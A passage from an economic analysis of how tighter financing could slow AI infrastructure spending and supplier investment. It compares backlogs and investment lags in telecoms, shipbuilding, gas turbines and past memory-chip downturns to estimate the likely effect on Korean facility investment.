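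Hyperscalers have largely avoided this danger by issuing long-term debt. Meta has sold bonds that run until 2065, and Alphabet has issued a 100-year note (Rijo, 2026, *AI's debt bill*). But AI hardware lasts only four to six years, so Meta would have to replace it about seven to ten times over the life of a 40-year bond. Although hyperscalers don't need to refinance their existing debt soon, they may have to borrow again to buy the next generation of chips.

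Sellers that lend to or invest in their buyers can lose both sales and the money they put in when other lenders withdraw, as happened in telecoms in 2000–2001. Suppose a chip designer invests $10 billion in an AI developer, which borrows another $20 billion and orders $30 billion of chips. If the lenders withdraw, the developer can pay for only a third of its order. The designer loses two-thirds of the sale and probably much of the value of its investment, which leaves it less able to finance other customers.

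Vamvakidis and Wu (2026) count 14 of these arrangements since 2023 in *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks*, their summary of the International Monetary Fund's October *Global Financial Stability Report*. Companies put in about $300 billion of equity and $650 billion of debt in exchange for $1.4 trillion of future revenue commitments. The funding equals about 68% of the promised revenue, but it may pay for a smaller share because the buyers also have other expenses.

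The IMF worries that trouble at a company receiving such investment would lower forecasts of its suppliers' revenue, and with them the value of the debt in these deals. The Bank of Korea gave a similar warning in its September 10 monetary policy report. According to 홍, the bank said seller finance could spread financial risk between companies and lead to overinvestment, and that hidden losses could emerge all at once if credit conditions worsened. It also noted that big technology companies can no longer easily pay for their investment from internal funds, which makes that investment more sensitive to financial conditions.

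矢作 (2026), in *米国：AI関連投資の持続性を左右する3つの要因*, from the Daiwa Institute of Research in Japan, describes how a loss of funding could start with hyperscalers rather than lenders. If hyperscalers paid more attention to whether AI makes money and became choosier about their investments as a result, the developers and suppliers that rely on circular financing would lose funding even if interest rates didn't change.

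Lenders can also be more exposed to a few of their borrowers' customers than they realise. For example, a fund may lend to a data-centre owner, a server maker and a power supplier that all depend on the same hyperscaler. If that hyperscaler cuts its plans, the fund may stop lending to all three at once.

Much of this lending takes place outside banks and bond markets, where outsiders can see little of it. *Financing the AI boom* (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026) estimates that private credit funds have more than $200 billion in outstanding loans to AI-related companies. Banks in turn lend to the funds. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, estimates that banks provide about $220 billion in drawn and undrawn credit lines to private credit of all kinds, according to Shaping Tomorrow. Commercial estimates run as high as $500 billion.

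Agreed credit lines are less reliable when they come from direct-lending funds. Vamvakidis and Wu warn that these funds have promised to lend on demand and could run short of money if many borrowers drew on their credit lines at once. A small component supplier with such a line might then be in the situation described in the last row of the table above, while Amazon could still borrow from its banks.

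None of this amounts to a credit squeeze yet. In *IMF呼吁采取行动防范三大金融稳定风险*, 耿 and 刘 (2026) report that the IMF still described financial conditions as relatively loose in October. In April, the IMF's *Global Financial Markets Confront the War in the Middle East* (2026) listed hyperscalers' capital spending among the factors that had supported share prices. But by October, weaker AI investment and profits were the first of the three risks the IMF highlighted.

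The Korea Center for International Finance, which monitors markets for the government, expects AI investment to support world growth in 2027 but sees the bottleneck for that investment moving from chips to financing, 양 (2026) reports in *AI 투자 병목, '반도체'에서 '자금 조달'로*. פדובה reports that S&P has lowered its outlook for Meta's credit rating to negative and expects the company to have a $71 billion cash shortfall in 2027.

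### How quickly investment responds

Investment usually takes more than a year to show the full effect of tighter credit. Simon Gilchrist and Egon Zakrajšek measured this in *Credit Spreads and Business Cycle Fluctuations* (2012). They took the extra interest that American companies pay on their bonds, removed the part that reflects expected defaults, and called the remainder the excess bond premium. It measures how willing investors are to lend. After the premium rose unexpectedly by about 0.2 percentage points, GDP was lowest five quarters later, at about 0.5% below trend. Investment fell further and took longer to recover.

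Changes in interest rates affect investment with a similar delay. In *Nominal Rigidities and the Dynamic Effects of a Shock to Monetary Policy* (2005), Lawrence Christiano, Martin Eichenbaum and Charles Evans found that investment responded most strongly about six quarters after an unexpected change in the Federal Reserve's interest rate. The effect had largely disappeared after about three years.

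Both studies assume that investment doesn't react in the quarter when the shock occurs, which helps them separate cause from effect. They therefore can't show whether some firms respond immediately. Christiano and colleagues also built the slow response into their economic model:

capital added = *I*(*t*) × [1 − *S*(*I*(*t*) / *I*(*t* − 1))]

*I*(*t*) is investment in quarter *t*, and *S* is the fraction of it that firms waste by changing investment too quickly. *S* is zero when investment is steady and grows the faster investment rises or falls, so firms in the model adjust gradually. The formula fits economy-wide data, but it assumes that cancelling a tool order is costly in the same way as rushing one, which may be wrong for chipmakers.

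Firms' plans change sooner than their spending. Lamont's *Investment Plans and Stock Returns* (2000) used a US government survey of how much firms intended to invest in the coming year. These plans explained more than three-quarters of the variation in yearly investment growth. They also responded to changes in the return that investors demanded for taking risks, while actual spending followed with a delay. This suggests that a credit shock in mid-2027 would quickly affect companies' plans for 2028 but have much less effect on their spending in 2027.

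The construction process explains how this can happen. A lender typically commits money to a plant before work begins and pays it out in stages. When credit tightens, the lender refuses new projects but goes on paying for existing ones as long as the borrower meets its conditions. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that an industry approves $800 million of plants a quarter and spends the money evenly over eight quarters. Lenders then refuse all new projects for two quarters before returning to normal, and firms never make up the lost projects:

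| Quarter | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Approvals ($ million) | 800 | 0 | 0 | 800 | 800 | 800 | 800 |
| Investment ($ million) | 800 | 700 | 600 | 600 | 600 | 700 | 800 |

Approvals stop at once and recover fully by quarter 3. Investment never falls by more than 25%, but it stays at its low until quarter 8, a year and a half after lending has returned to normal. A government that saw approvals recover might withdraw its support much too early.

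These lags are measured from the credit shock, not from the fall in AI spending. If tighter credit makes hyperscalers and suppliers stop approving projects in the same month, investment by both could reach its low five or six quarters later. The lag between AI spending and factory investment would be close to zero, even though each took more than a year to respond to the shock. The Chinese broker's one-year delay fits better when the trouble starts with the hyperscalers and reaches suppliers only through the hyperscalers' orders.

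### Is AI spending becoming more sensitive to interest rates?

Writing on Econbrowser, Menzie Chinn expects hyperscalers' investment to become more sensitive to interest rates, "perhaps dramatically", as they borrow more. If so, a rise in rates could end the boom faster than past experience suggests.

AI equipment is less sensitive to interest rates than most investment because it wears out or becomes obsolete quickly. Ignoring taxes and price changes, the yearly cost of using a piece of equipment is:

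yearly cost = purchase price × (interest rate + share of value lost each year)

A server that lasts five years loses about 20% of its value a year. If the interest rate rises from 5% to 6%, the yearly cost of using the server rises from 25% to 26% of its price, an increase of 4%. The same rise makes a building that loses 3% of its value a year 12.5% more expensive to use. For a campus that is two-thirds computing equipment, the increase is about 5%, which would hardly change the plans of a hyperscaler that expects demand for AI to double.

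Borrowing doesn't change this arithmetic much as long as lenders charge everyone a similar rate. One extra percentage point on this year's $182 billion of bonds would cost the five companies $1.8 billion a year, compared with roughly $790 billion of capital spending. Chinn's claim makes more sense for companies that pay a higher premium as they borrow more, or that lenders might refuse altogether, and Oracle is closer to that position than Microsoft.

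So far, the data don't show AI investment becoming more sensitive to interest rates. Chinn's charts show AI-related investment still growing in the third quarter of 2026, despite high bond yields. That could mean AI spending is insensitive to interest rates, or that demand for AI was strong enough to hide their effect. Chinn expects sensitivity to increase but doesn't claim to have observed it.

July's rise in the cost of insuring hyperscalers' debt offers another small test of whether financing conditions affect spending. Between July and October, the combined 2026 spending guidance of Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft fell only slightly, from $720–745 billion to $720–740 billion by Fitzgerald's count. The fall came from Microsoft, which blamed its cut on late deliveries, while Meta raised the bottom of its range. Three months is too short to rule out an effect, because investment usually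 takes more than a year to respond fully. Guidance for 2027 will be more informative, especially if the companies whose borrowing costs rose most plan to spend less than the others.

Higher interest rates could weaken smaller suppliers' investment while AI orders are still rising. The Bank of Korea raised its policy rate from 2.50% to 2.75% in July, partly because the chip boom was adding to inflation. In 김명실's *호황의 역설* (2026), the broker iM Securities forecast that the rate would reach 3.25% in the first half of 2027. SK hynix can ignore an increase of that size, but a small Korean firm that borrows to make parts for chipmaking tools may not be able to.

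### Financing data that would show the speed of a downturn

International accounting rules require Samsung, SK hynix and TSMC to disclose how much they have contracted to spend on plant and equipment but have not yet spent. If these commitments fell while capital spending held steady, the companies would be finishing existing projects without starting enough new ones to replace them, and investment would probably decline over the following year or more. If both fell in the same quarter, the companies would be cancelling or postponing work already under way.

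Other financing data would help to show which kind of downturn had begun:

| | Slow downturn | Fast downturn |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hyperscalers' bond sales | Investors demand a higher premium but still buy | Companies withdraw sales or accept much less than they wanted |
| Hyperscalers' commitments | Existing leases and purchases run their course, with fewer new ones | Companies pay to leave leases and purchase contracts |
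| Credit lines | Mostly unused | Many companies draw on them in the same few weeks |
| Customer deposits | Suppliers keep them and deliver the goods | Customers forfeit deposits or ask for refunds |
| Suppliers' debt | Most of it falls due after their current plants open | Large repayments fall due while cash flow is falling |
| Loans from sellers to buyers | Buyers repay on schedule | Sellers extend the loans or write them off |

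Data on credit lines and private loans are the hardest to obtain and usually arrive a quarter or more late. Bond premiums are available daily but can give false alarms, as share prices and Tobin's *q* do. A jump in premiums would be much stronger evidence of a fast downturn if suppliers' contracted spending also fell in their next quarterly accounts.

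## How long the delay lasted in telecoms, shipbuilding and gas turbines

Makers of telecoms equipment, ships and gas turbines all had long order backlogs when their booms ended, in 2000, 2008 and about 2001 respectively. These backlogs protected some makers much more than others. Sales at Cisco, the American maker of internet equipment, fell 30% in a single quarter, while the world's shipyards delivered more ships every year until 2011.

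| | Telecoms equipment | Ships | US gas turbines |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Peak in customers' orders | late 2000 | 2007, with the collapse from September 2008 | 2000 or 2001† |
| Peak in suppliers' deliveries | quarter to January 2001 (Cisco) | 2011 | 2002† |
| Peak in suppliers' own investment | 2000 at Nortel,† 2001 at Corning† | new Chinese yards: 2008 or earlier; total spending: not known | not known |
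| Lag from orders to deliveries | a quarter or less | four years from the peak, three from the collapse | one or two years† |
| Lag from orders to suppliers' investment | from none to about a year† | new yards: a year or less; total spending: not known | not known |

(† Weakly supported. These dates rest on companies' annual totals or general accounts of the period.)

The timing of suppliers' own investment is the hardest of the three to establish. Cisco outsourced most of its manufacturing, the Chinese shipyard data have a gap at the crucial moment, and General Electric (GE) combined its turbine plants with other businesses in its accounts.

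Ship deliveries are easier to date. A delivered ship is an investment by the shipowner, just as a tool delivered to SK hynix in Korea is Korean facility investment. The shipping cycle can therefore help show how long chipmakers' spending on tools might continue after they stop ordering.

### Telecoms: a 26-week queue that disappeared

Late in 2000, Cisco had so many orders that it was telling customers to wait 26 weeks, according to the trade magazine eWeek. Then telephone companies and internet start-ups abruptly ordered less, and some cancelled orders they had already placed. John Chambers, Cisco's chief executive, said growth went from 70% to below zero in January 2001.

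| Quarter ending | July 2000 | Jan 2001 | April 2001 | July 2001 | Oct 2001 | Jan 2002 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cisco's sales, $ billion | 5.7 | 6.7 | 4.7 | 4.3 | 4.4 | 4.8 |

A 26-week queue of firm orders would have kept Cisco's sales up until the summer of 2001, but they had fallen 36% by then. These figures come from CNN Money's *Cisco's profit slides* (2001) and Cisco (2002).

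The backlog gave so little protection mainly because customers could cancel orders almost for free. In its annual filing for 2001, Cisco told investors that customers sometimes changed delivery dates or cancelled orders "without significant penalty", so it didn't consider its backlog a reliable guide to future sales.

Cisco's reported backlog was also much smaller than its full queue of orders, because it counted only those due to ship within 90 days. In September 2000 it was $3.40 billion, or about seven weeks of sales at the rate of the January quarter. A year later, sales had fallen by about a third from that rate, but the backlog of $2.03 billion still covered about six weeks of sales at the lower rate.

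Annual figures would also not have shown the turn. Cisco (2001) reported that sales for the year to July 2001 rose 18% to $22.3 billion, even though second-half sales were about a third lower than first-half sales. The dates for ships and turbines come mostly from annual figures, so they could be wrong by several quarters.

Cisco went from expanding to closing sites within about three months of its highest sales ever. Its finance chief, Larry Carter, said in April 2001 that demand had exceeded expectations for most of 2000, and that Cisco had kept adding inventory and capacity to meet it. In May, Cisco wrote off $2.2 billion of excess inventory and took a $1.17 billion charge, partly to cut jobs and close surplus facilities.

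Cisco responded quickly, but it is a poor guide to factory investment because its own plants mostly did final assembly. Contractors made and tested the circuit boards, and much of the factory building during the boom took place at those contractors and at component makers.

Nortel, a Canadian rival that made much more of its own equipment, also cut back quickly. Its revenue fell from about $30 billion in 2000 to about $17.5 billion in 2001 and less than $11 billion in 2002. Its capital spending had already dropped from about $1.9 billion to $1.3 billion in 2001.

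Corning, the American maker of optical fibre, took longer to cut its capital spending. It had started several large plants during the boom, and its spending rose from about $1.5 billion in 2000 to about $1.8 billion in 2001, then fell by roughly 80% in 2002. That timing matches the Chinese broker's one-year delay almost exactly. Corning sold to many of the same customers as Nortel and went through the same slump, so it most likely took longer because it had more unfinished plant.

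Lucent, AT&T's former equipment arm, is less useful for dating the cycle. It was late with a new generation of optical equipment and began missing its profit targets in early 2000, before the industry's downturn. But its case shows how seller finance made orders less reliable, because some of the demand in its order book existed only because Lucent was lending customers the money. By late 2000, it had promised them around $8 billion of credit. Its customer Winstar, a wireless carrier, went bankrupt in April 2001 after Lucent refused to lend it more, and Lucent lost much of the money it had already lent.

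American business investment in equipment and software peaked in the second half of 2000 and fell through 2001. The fall mostly reflects customers cutting their purchases, as it would in an AI slowdown, so it doesn't help show when suppliers' own investment fell.

### Ships: three more years of rising deliveries

Orders for ships fell even more than orders for telecoms equipment. By value, worldwide orders dropped 85% between 2007 and 2009, according to figures in eShipTrading's *Global Shipbuilding Crisis*:

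| | 2007 | 2008 | 2009 | 2010 | 2011 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New ship orders, $ billion | 269.4 | 178.8 | 40.4 | 100.1 | 90.4 |

Most of the fall in demand for new ships came after September 2008. CESA, the European shipyards' association, said in a statement carried by Marine Link that demand had fallen by 92% since then. In the first quarter of 2009, the world's yards built 11.5 million compensated gross tons (CGT, a measure of ship size adjusted for how complicated the ship is to build) and received orders for 1.1 million.

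At the end of March 2009, shipyards in Korea, Japan and China had orders for about 151 million compensated gross tons, or 48 months of work at the 2008 rate, according to an OECD statement reproduced in *OECD bemoans shipbuilding overcapacity* (2009). The OECD added that nobody knew how many of those orders customers would try to cancel or postpone.

In the end, deliveries held up well. PresseBox's *Challenging times ahead for shipyards* reports that the capacity of ships delivered fell in 2012 for the first time in more than a decade, but was still comparable to 2010 and 2011. The large drop was expected in 2013, to around 100 million deadweight tons (the weight a ship can carry). Orders in 2012 were only about half that. Much of the effect on shipyards' work therefore came more than four years after orders collapsed.

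The timing was similar in Korea. OECD's *Peer review of the Korean shipbuilding industry and related government policies* finds that the crisis began to affect activity at Korean yards only in 2011. A newer chapter, OECD's *Global perspectives*, also puts the peak in Korean completions in 2011, although elsewhere it refers to a production peak in 2009. A 2009 peak would have come only about a year after orders collapsed, but the world figures fit 2011 better.

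### Cancelled and late ships

There is no reliable total for cancellations. In July 2009, Harald Neple, who chaired the OECD's shipbuilding group, said strong order books had protected yards at first but cancellations were increasing, according to IndustriALL's *Global shipbuilding industry faces choppy waters*. CESA said buyers and their banks were pressing yards to accept delays and cancellations. Yards resisted but often had to give in because many buyers had no financing.

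Drewry, a shipping consultancy, calculated that shipyards would have to roughly double their 2008 output of 36 million compensated gross tonnes (CGT) to deliver everything scheduled for 2009, Marine Link reported. At their first-quarter pace, they would build 46 million CGT that year, so more than a third of the scheduled work would be late.

Customers caused only some of these delays. Drewry said many yards had promised dates based on "wishful thinking", so some ships would have been late even in a boom. Whatever the cause, the delays spread the same work over more years and helped postpone the fall in deliveries. Delays could also make a backlog of chipmaking tools scheduled for 2028 last longer than planned.

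### When the shipyards stopped expanding

Chinese companies stopped planning new yards long before deliveries fell. *Industrial Policy Implementation* (Barwick, Kalouptsidi and Zahur, 2025) examines China's shipbuilding industry from 1998 to 2014. More than 30 new yards opened each year during the boom, but only 15 did in 2009, and by about 2011 very few did.

The government caused much of this decline. It stopped accepting applications for new yards in 2009 but let companies finish projects it had already approved. Some of the yards that entered shipbuilding after 2009 had therefore been approved during the boom, while others were existing repair yards that had begun to build ships.

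The yards' total investment held up better than the number of new yards. It had quadrupled in 2006 alone, and Barwick and colleagues found that it stayed high after the financial crisis while ship prices plummeted. This looks like a long delay, but its end can't be dated exactly because the official survey has no data for 2010. The researchers calculated investment from yearly changes in each firm's capital, so they couldn't measure it for 2009 or 2010.

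Subsidies are another reason not to read too much into the delay, since Chinese yards might have cut back much sooner if they had depended on their customers alone. The authors estimate that the government gave the industry about $91 billion in support between 2006 and 2013, most of it through cheap land and easier licensing for new yards, and that this raised investment by 140%. After 2009, the government also increased its investment subsidies for existing yards.

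Every $100 of subsidies raised shipbuilders' lifetime profits by only $18, partly because the money attracted inefficient firms. The study found that supporting investment in slumps would have raised long-term profits almost twice as much as supporting it in booms, which is when China mostly did so. A government that wanted to protect chip factories from an AI slowdown would probably get more for its money if it waited for the slowdown.

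Korean shipbuilders also finished projects they had already started. Hyundai Heavy Industries began building a yard at Gunsan in 2008 and completed it in 2010, about a year and a half after orders collapsed. The yard added capacity to an industry that already had too much, and Hyundai closed it in 2017.

There is no good data series for total investment by Korean shipyards. The OECD estimates their capacity from the most each yard delivered over the previous three years. On that measure, capacity rose from 3.9 million compensated gross tonnes in 2000 to a peak of 17.6 million in 2011, then fell to 11.3 million in 2022. Because the measure is based on deliveries, it doesn't show when yards were building docks. When the OECD used a 15-year window, capacity peaked in 2024.

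Korean shipyards employed 153,769 people in 2010 and 203,441 in 2014, an increase of 32% during a slump in ordinary shipbuilding. Employment probably rose because the yards had taken on work for offshore oil and gas companies. Oil prices collapsed in 2014, and by 2017 employment had fallen by 46%. The offshore boom had probably hidden the shipping slump's effect on jobs, so employment figures alone could make it seem that the slump took six years to reach Korean workers.

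gCaptain's *Global Ship Order Book Hits 17-Year High as Tanker Orders Surge* reports that RS Platou, a Norwegian shipbroker, counted 127 Chinese yards in 2011, up from 22 in 2002. The firm later estimated that the world's yards had withdrawn about a third of their potential 2008 capacity, according to Marine Link. They did this partly by cutting overtime and extra shifts, so some capacity disappeared without any yard closing. Capacity that depends on workers can fall within weeks, but much less of a chip plant's capacity depends on them, because most of the cost is in tools.

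### How queues steady orders

Long queues protect suppliers after a boom, but they also restrain orders during it. Kalouptsidi (2014), in *Time to Build and Fluctuations in Bulk Shipping*, modelled shipowners who decide each quarter whether to order a ship, keep operating one or scrap it. An owner orders a ship if

*β*^*T* × expected value of the ship on delivery > cost of ordering it

Here *T* is the number of years until delivery, which grows with the yards' backlog, and *β* (beta) is the value today of a dollar received in a year. (The original uses quarters.)

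Suppose a ship costs $50 million, will be worth $60 million on delivery and *β* is 0.91, which corresponds to a required return of about 10% a year. With a one-year wait, the ship is worth about $55 million today, so the buyer orders it. With a four-year wait, it is worth about $41 million, so the buyer doesn't. Longer queues therefore deter some buyers in a boom, and some of them return when queues shorten in a slump.

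Kalouptsidi estimated the model using prices of second-hand ships, which directly reflect what owners think a ship is worth. She then simulated the industry with the actual, varying waits and with a fixed wait. Investment was 45% less volatile with the varying waits, according to a survey of the field, *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021).

The survey also reports that construction time made the fleet 15% larger. This is hard to reconcile with Kalouptsidi's own summary, in which prices fall when construction time is removed. Lower prices would suggest that the fleet is larger without construction time, so the survey may have reversed the comparison.

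The 45% is encouraging for AI but may not apply to it. In the model, as the survey describes it, shipyards deliver every ship ordered, so the queue can't collapse as Cisco's did. A long wait also restrains orders only if customers correctly judge what the equipment will be worth when it arrives.

*Waves in Ship Prices and Investment* (Greenwood and Hanson, 2015) found that when ships carrying dry cargo such as coal and grain were earning a lot, owners often paid high prices for them and ordered more, but earned low returns afterwards. Greenwood and Hanson attribute this to owners expecting high demand to last longer than it did and partly overlooking that competitors were ordering ships too.

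A hypothetical example shows how the mistakes add up. Suppose there are 100 ships with enough work for all of them, and each earns $5 million a year. For every ship the market is short, each ship earns another $0.5 million. If demand rises to 120 ships, the market is 20 short and each ship earns $15 million a year.

| | Demand on delivery | Fleet on delivery | Yearly earnings per ship |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
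| What owners expect | 120 | 110 | $10 million |
| Demand falls, but rivals order as expected | 110 | 110 | $5 million |
| Demand lasts, but rivals order more | 120 | 120 | $5 million |
| Both expectations are wrong | 110 | 120 | nothing |

Greenwood and Hanson's model fit the data only when it included both mistakes. The second is particularly relevant to memory makers, which are all ordering tools for 2028 in response to the same shortage. If they make the same mistake, a large order book would keep factory investment high for a while and make the eventual fall deeper.

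### Gas turbines: a record year after the boom had ended

In the late 1990s, deregulation allowed independent developers to build power stations and sell electricity at market prices in much of the United States. They ordered gas turbines by the dozen, sometimes before they had a site, because a place in GE's queue was valuable in itself. Orders peaked around 2000 or 2001. Wholesale electricity prices then fell, the energy trader Enron collapsed in December 2001, and lenders lost confidence in the industry.

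GE's power division nevertheless had its best year in 2002. Its revenue rose from about $15 billion in 2000 to about $23 billion in 2002, then fell to about $18.5 billion in 2003, when deliveries of large gas turbines dropped by nearly half. American power companies also added more gas-fired capacity in 2002 than in any other year.

The revenue figures slightly overstate how well GE's factories did in 2002 because they include hundreds of millions of dollars in fees from customers that cancelled orders.

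Other developers took delivery of turbines they couldn't use, put them in storage and tried to sell them. These orders kept GE's deliveries up in 2002 but hurt it later, because utilities could buy unused turbines from struggling developers instead. A data-centre company that accepted servers it didn't need could have the same effect on server makers, though stored servers would lose value much faster than turbines.

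GE cut jobs at its turbine plants during 2002 and 2003. Its published accounts don't show when it invested in those plants, because they combined gas turbines with steam turbines, nuclear equipment, servicing and, from 2002, wind turbines. The turbine cycle is therefore reasonable evidence that deliveries can stay high for a year or two, but it doesn't show how soon a supplier stops expanding.

### Does that memory limit turbine makers now?

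GE's turbine business, now part of GE Vernova, has since been through another slump. In December 2017, GE said it would cut 12,000 jobs in its power division after demand for large turbines fell. Many of today's managers will remember that slump at least as well as 2002.

The company is expanding cautiously. It has a queue of 116 gigawatts (GW) but plans to raise yearly output only from 20 GW to 30 GW by 2030.

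GE Vernova has reasons besides caution to limit its expansion. At the planned rate, it would clear its queue, including reservations, by about the beginning of 2031. If it doubled output to 40 GW a year by 2028, it would finish by the end of 2029, and the new plants would have had only about two years of work from current customers. Even a company that hadn't gone through 2002 might make the same choice. The shortage is also very profitable, so GE Vernova has little reason to expand faster.

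Cautious expansion would make a later fall in factory investment smaller, because a company that adds 50% to its capacity over four years has less to cancel than one that doubles it in two.

### Why the delays differed

| | Telecoms equipment | Ships | Gas turbines |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cost of cancelling | little or nothing at Cisco | instalments already paid | fees, usually higher for turbines close to completion |
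| Wait for delivery | up to six months | up to about four years | roughly two to three years |
| Useful life | about five years, much longer for fibre | 20 to 30 years | 25 years or more |
| Typical buyer | carriers and start-ups with heavy debts | shipowners that rely on bank loans | developers that rely on loans and bonds |

Contract terms probably explain most of the difference between Cisco and the shipyards. Shipowners usually pay in instalments as construction reaches certain stages. As with a deposit on a chipmaking tool, an owner who can walk away from the remaining payments is better off cancelling if the ship's value has fallen by more than the owner has paid. If the ship is worth 40% less than its contract price, an owner who has paid 20% of that price is better off cancelling, but one who has paid 60% is better off taking the ship.

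The owners who had ordered most recently had paid the least and were due to receive their ships last. Cancellations would therefore have fallen mainly on ships due later, which may explain how deliveries could rise until 2011 while customers were cancelling. They would have weakened a yard's case for expanding more than they reduced near-term deliveries, because a new dock would have been used to build those later ships.

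Useful life affects how long orders stay low afterwards. If demand isn't growing, a surplus takes this long to disappear without any deliveries:

years without deliveries = surplus as a share of the stock / share of the stock that wears out each year

RS Platou once put the surplus in the merchant fleet at about 6%. Ships that last 25 years wear out at 4% a year, so the surplus would take a year and a half to clear. If servers last five years, 20% wear out each year, and the same surplus would clear in under four months. Server orders can therefore recover much sooner, perhaps before a chipmaker has finished the plants it started in the boom. Cisco's sales were rising again by the end of 2001, whereas fibre laid during the boom stayed unused for years and Corning waited much longer for a recovery.

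A contract protects a supplier only if the customer can pay. Shipyards had far better contracts than Cisco, but many still had to accept delays when banks withdrew financing. GE also had to accept delays once developers ran out of credit. Suppliers to Amazon or Microsoft are much safer, though a customer with plenty of cash can also afford to pay a fee to cancel.

Construction time affected suppliers' own investment more than their deliveries. Corning and Hyundai Heavy had large projects under way when demand fell, and both kept spending for a year or more, while Cisco had hardly any factories to finish.

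### AI servers, chipmaking tools and power equipment

AI servers are most like Cisco's routers. They become obsolete quickly, some buyers depend on money from suppliers, and assembly plants are fast to build. Dell's backlog in October 2025 covered about ten months of sales, compared with Cisco's seven weeks, but a backlog gives little protection if customers can cancel cheaply. The main difference is that most demand comes from hyperscalers, which are far more solvent than the telecoms start-ups of 2000. Server makers' sales could still fall within a quarter or two of a cut in orders, and their investment could fall soon after.

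Like ships, chipmaking tools are expensive and last for many years, and toolmakers' queues now stretch into 2028. When ship orders collapsed, shipyards had a four-year backlog, and deliveries began to fall about three years later. If tool deliveries also held up for three-quarters of the queue, a two-year wait would keep chipmakers' investment from falling for about 18 months after they stopped ordering. This is only a rough estimate because it is based on a single shipbuilding cycle.

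The comparison is weakest on how much customers have paid in advance. Before the current rush, Applied Materials' advance billings were only about 16% of the backlog it reported a year later. By the rule for ships, a chipmaker that had paid that share would cancel if the tool's value to it fell by more than 16%, which could easily happen in a memory glut. Chipmakers may have paid more for their places in the 2028 queue. If they haven't, tool orders have waiting times like a shipyard's but terms closer to Cisco's, and deliveries could drop well before 18 months had passed.

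Power equipment is the best protected of the three. Turbines and transformers last for decades, and many of the buyers are utilities with steady incomes rather than developers like those that failed after 2001.

More than half of GE Vernova's turbine queue consists of reservations. Like the latest ship orders of 2008, these are due last, and customers have probably paid the least for them. If customers gave up their reservations in an AI slowdown, GE Vernova could decide in 2027 not to expand beyond 24 GW a year and still deliver more turbines each year until 2028.

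## How long the delay lasted in memory chips, and what is forecast for Korea

The memory chip market has had two sharp downturns in the past decade. Samsung and SK hynix were the main suppliers in both, and the big cloud companies were already among their largest customers. Korean facility investment peaked about two quarters before chip exports in 2018, but about three quarters after them in 2022.

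### Dating the two downturns

| | 2018–2019 | 2022–2023 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capital spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft | up about 60% in 2018 and 8% in 2019 | up about 20% in 2022, down 7% in 2023 |
| Peak in DRAM contract prices | September 2018 | summer 2021, with the steepest falls from mid-2022 |
| Peak in Korea's monthly chip exports | September 2018 | March 2022 |
| First fall in chip exports on a year earlier | December 2018 | August 2022 |
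| Peak in Korean facility investment | first quarter of 2018 | fourth quarter of 2022 |

(The spending totals come from company accounts and use Microsoft's financial years, which end in June. The export dates are from Korean customs data and the investment dates from the national accounts. Revisions could move the investment peaks by a quarter.)

Chip exports fell by about a quarter both times, from $126.7 billion to $93.9 billion in 2019 and from $129.2 billion to $98.6 billion in 2023. The contract price of a common DRAM chip dropped by roughly two-thirds in each downturn.

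The four cloud companies' spending still grew in 2019, though more slowly, yet Korean chip exports fell 26%. The companies had stocked up on memory during the shortage of 2017 and 2018, so they could use those stocks in their servers and order less. Phone makers were also buying less. Slower growth in AI infrastructure spending could therefore be enough to cause a large fall in memory exports.

The second downturn had less to do with data centres. People had bought computers and phones early in the pandemic and didn't need new ones in 2022. The fall in the cloud companies' spending in 2023 came entirely from Amazon, whose figures include warehouses, which it was building more slowly. The other three companies together spent about the same as in 2022. This downturn is weak evidence about how quickly a cut in data-centre budgets reaches Korea, but it still shows what chipmakers do with their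 factories when sales drop.

### What Samsung and SK hynix did

| | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Samsung, capital spending on chips | 27.3 | 23.7 | 22.6 | 32.9 | 43.6 | 47.9 | 48.4 | 46.3 |
| SK hynix, payments for plant and equipment | 9.1 | 16.0 | 13.9 | 10.1 | 12.5 | 19.0 | 8.3 | 15.9 |
| Total | 36 | 40 | 37 | 43 | 56 | 67 | 57 | 62 |

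(Trillions of won, from Samsung's earnings statements and SK hynix's cash-flow statements. Both companies' figures include plants abroad, so they don't measure Korean investment alone.)

The combined total fell in the same years as exports, by about 8% in 2019 and 15% in 2023, so on annual figures there was no full-year lag in either downturn. But the two companies behaved very differently.

SK hynix cut spending slowly the first time. In January 2019, four months after chip exports peaked, it said it would spend about 40% less on tools that year. But it was still paying for buildings and for machines it had already ordered, so its total payments fell by only 13% in 2019, then by another 27% in 2020. In July 2019 it also said it would reconsider when to install tools in M16, a plant it was building at Icheon, but it still finished the building in early 2021. This pattern fits the Chinese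 broker's one-year delay.

SK hynix moved much faster the second time. In June 2022 its board postponed a new plant at Cheongju, two months before chip exports first fell below their level of a year earlier. In October the company announced that it would cut investment in 2023 by more than half. Marcel Thieliant of Capital Economics has said that it cut capital spending by two-thirds that year, while its cash-flow statements show a fall of about 56%. The two-thirds figure is plausible because companies often pay for work after it is done, so SK hynix's actual investment in 2023 may have fallen by more than its payments did.

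The companies' finances explain much of the difference between 2019 and 2023. SK hynix made an operating profit of 2.7 trillion won in 2019 but lost 7.7 trillion in 2023, soon after taking on debt to buy Intel's flash-memory business. Samsung's chip division lost more in 2023, nearly 15 trillion won, yet its capital spending didn't fall. Samsung had other businesses to draw on, and it borrowed 20 trillion won from its display subsidiary.

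In September 2022 Micron, the American rival, told investors that in its next financial year it would spend nearly 50% less on chipmaking tools and more than double its spending on construction. Its total capital budget fell by about a third. This is good evidence that a memory maker in a slump postpones buying machines but keeps building clean-room space for later.

Companies can also pause a plant that is already under construction. SK hynix started building another Cheongju plant, M15X, in late 2022, paused it in 2023 and resumed work in 2024, when it needed space for high-bandwidth memory.

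### Why investment led exports in 2018 and followed them in 2022

Much of the early decline in Korean facility investment in 2018 came from display plants rather than chip plants. Samsung had just finished a large expansion of its phone display plants, and its spending on them dropped from 13.5 trillion won in 2017 to 2.9 trillion in 2018. Korean facility investment was then roughly 165 trillion won a year, so that cut alone could have lowered the total by up to 6%. The total actually fell by about 2%. Without the display plants, facility investment would probably have peaked later in 2018, at around the same time as chip exports.

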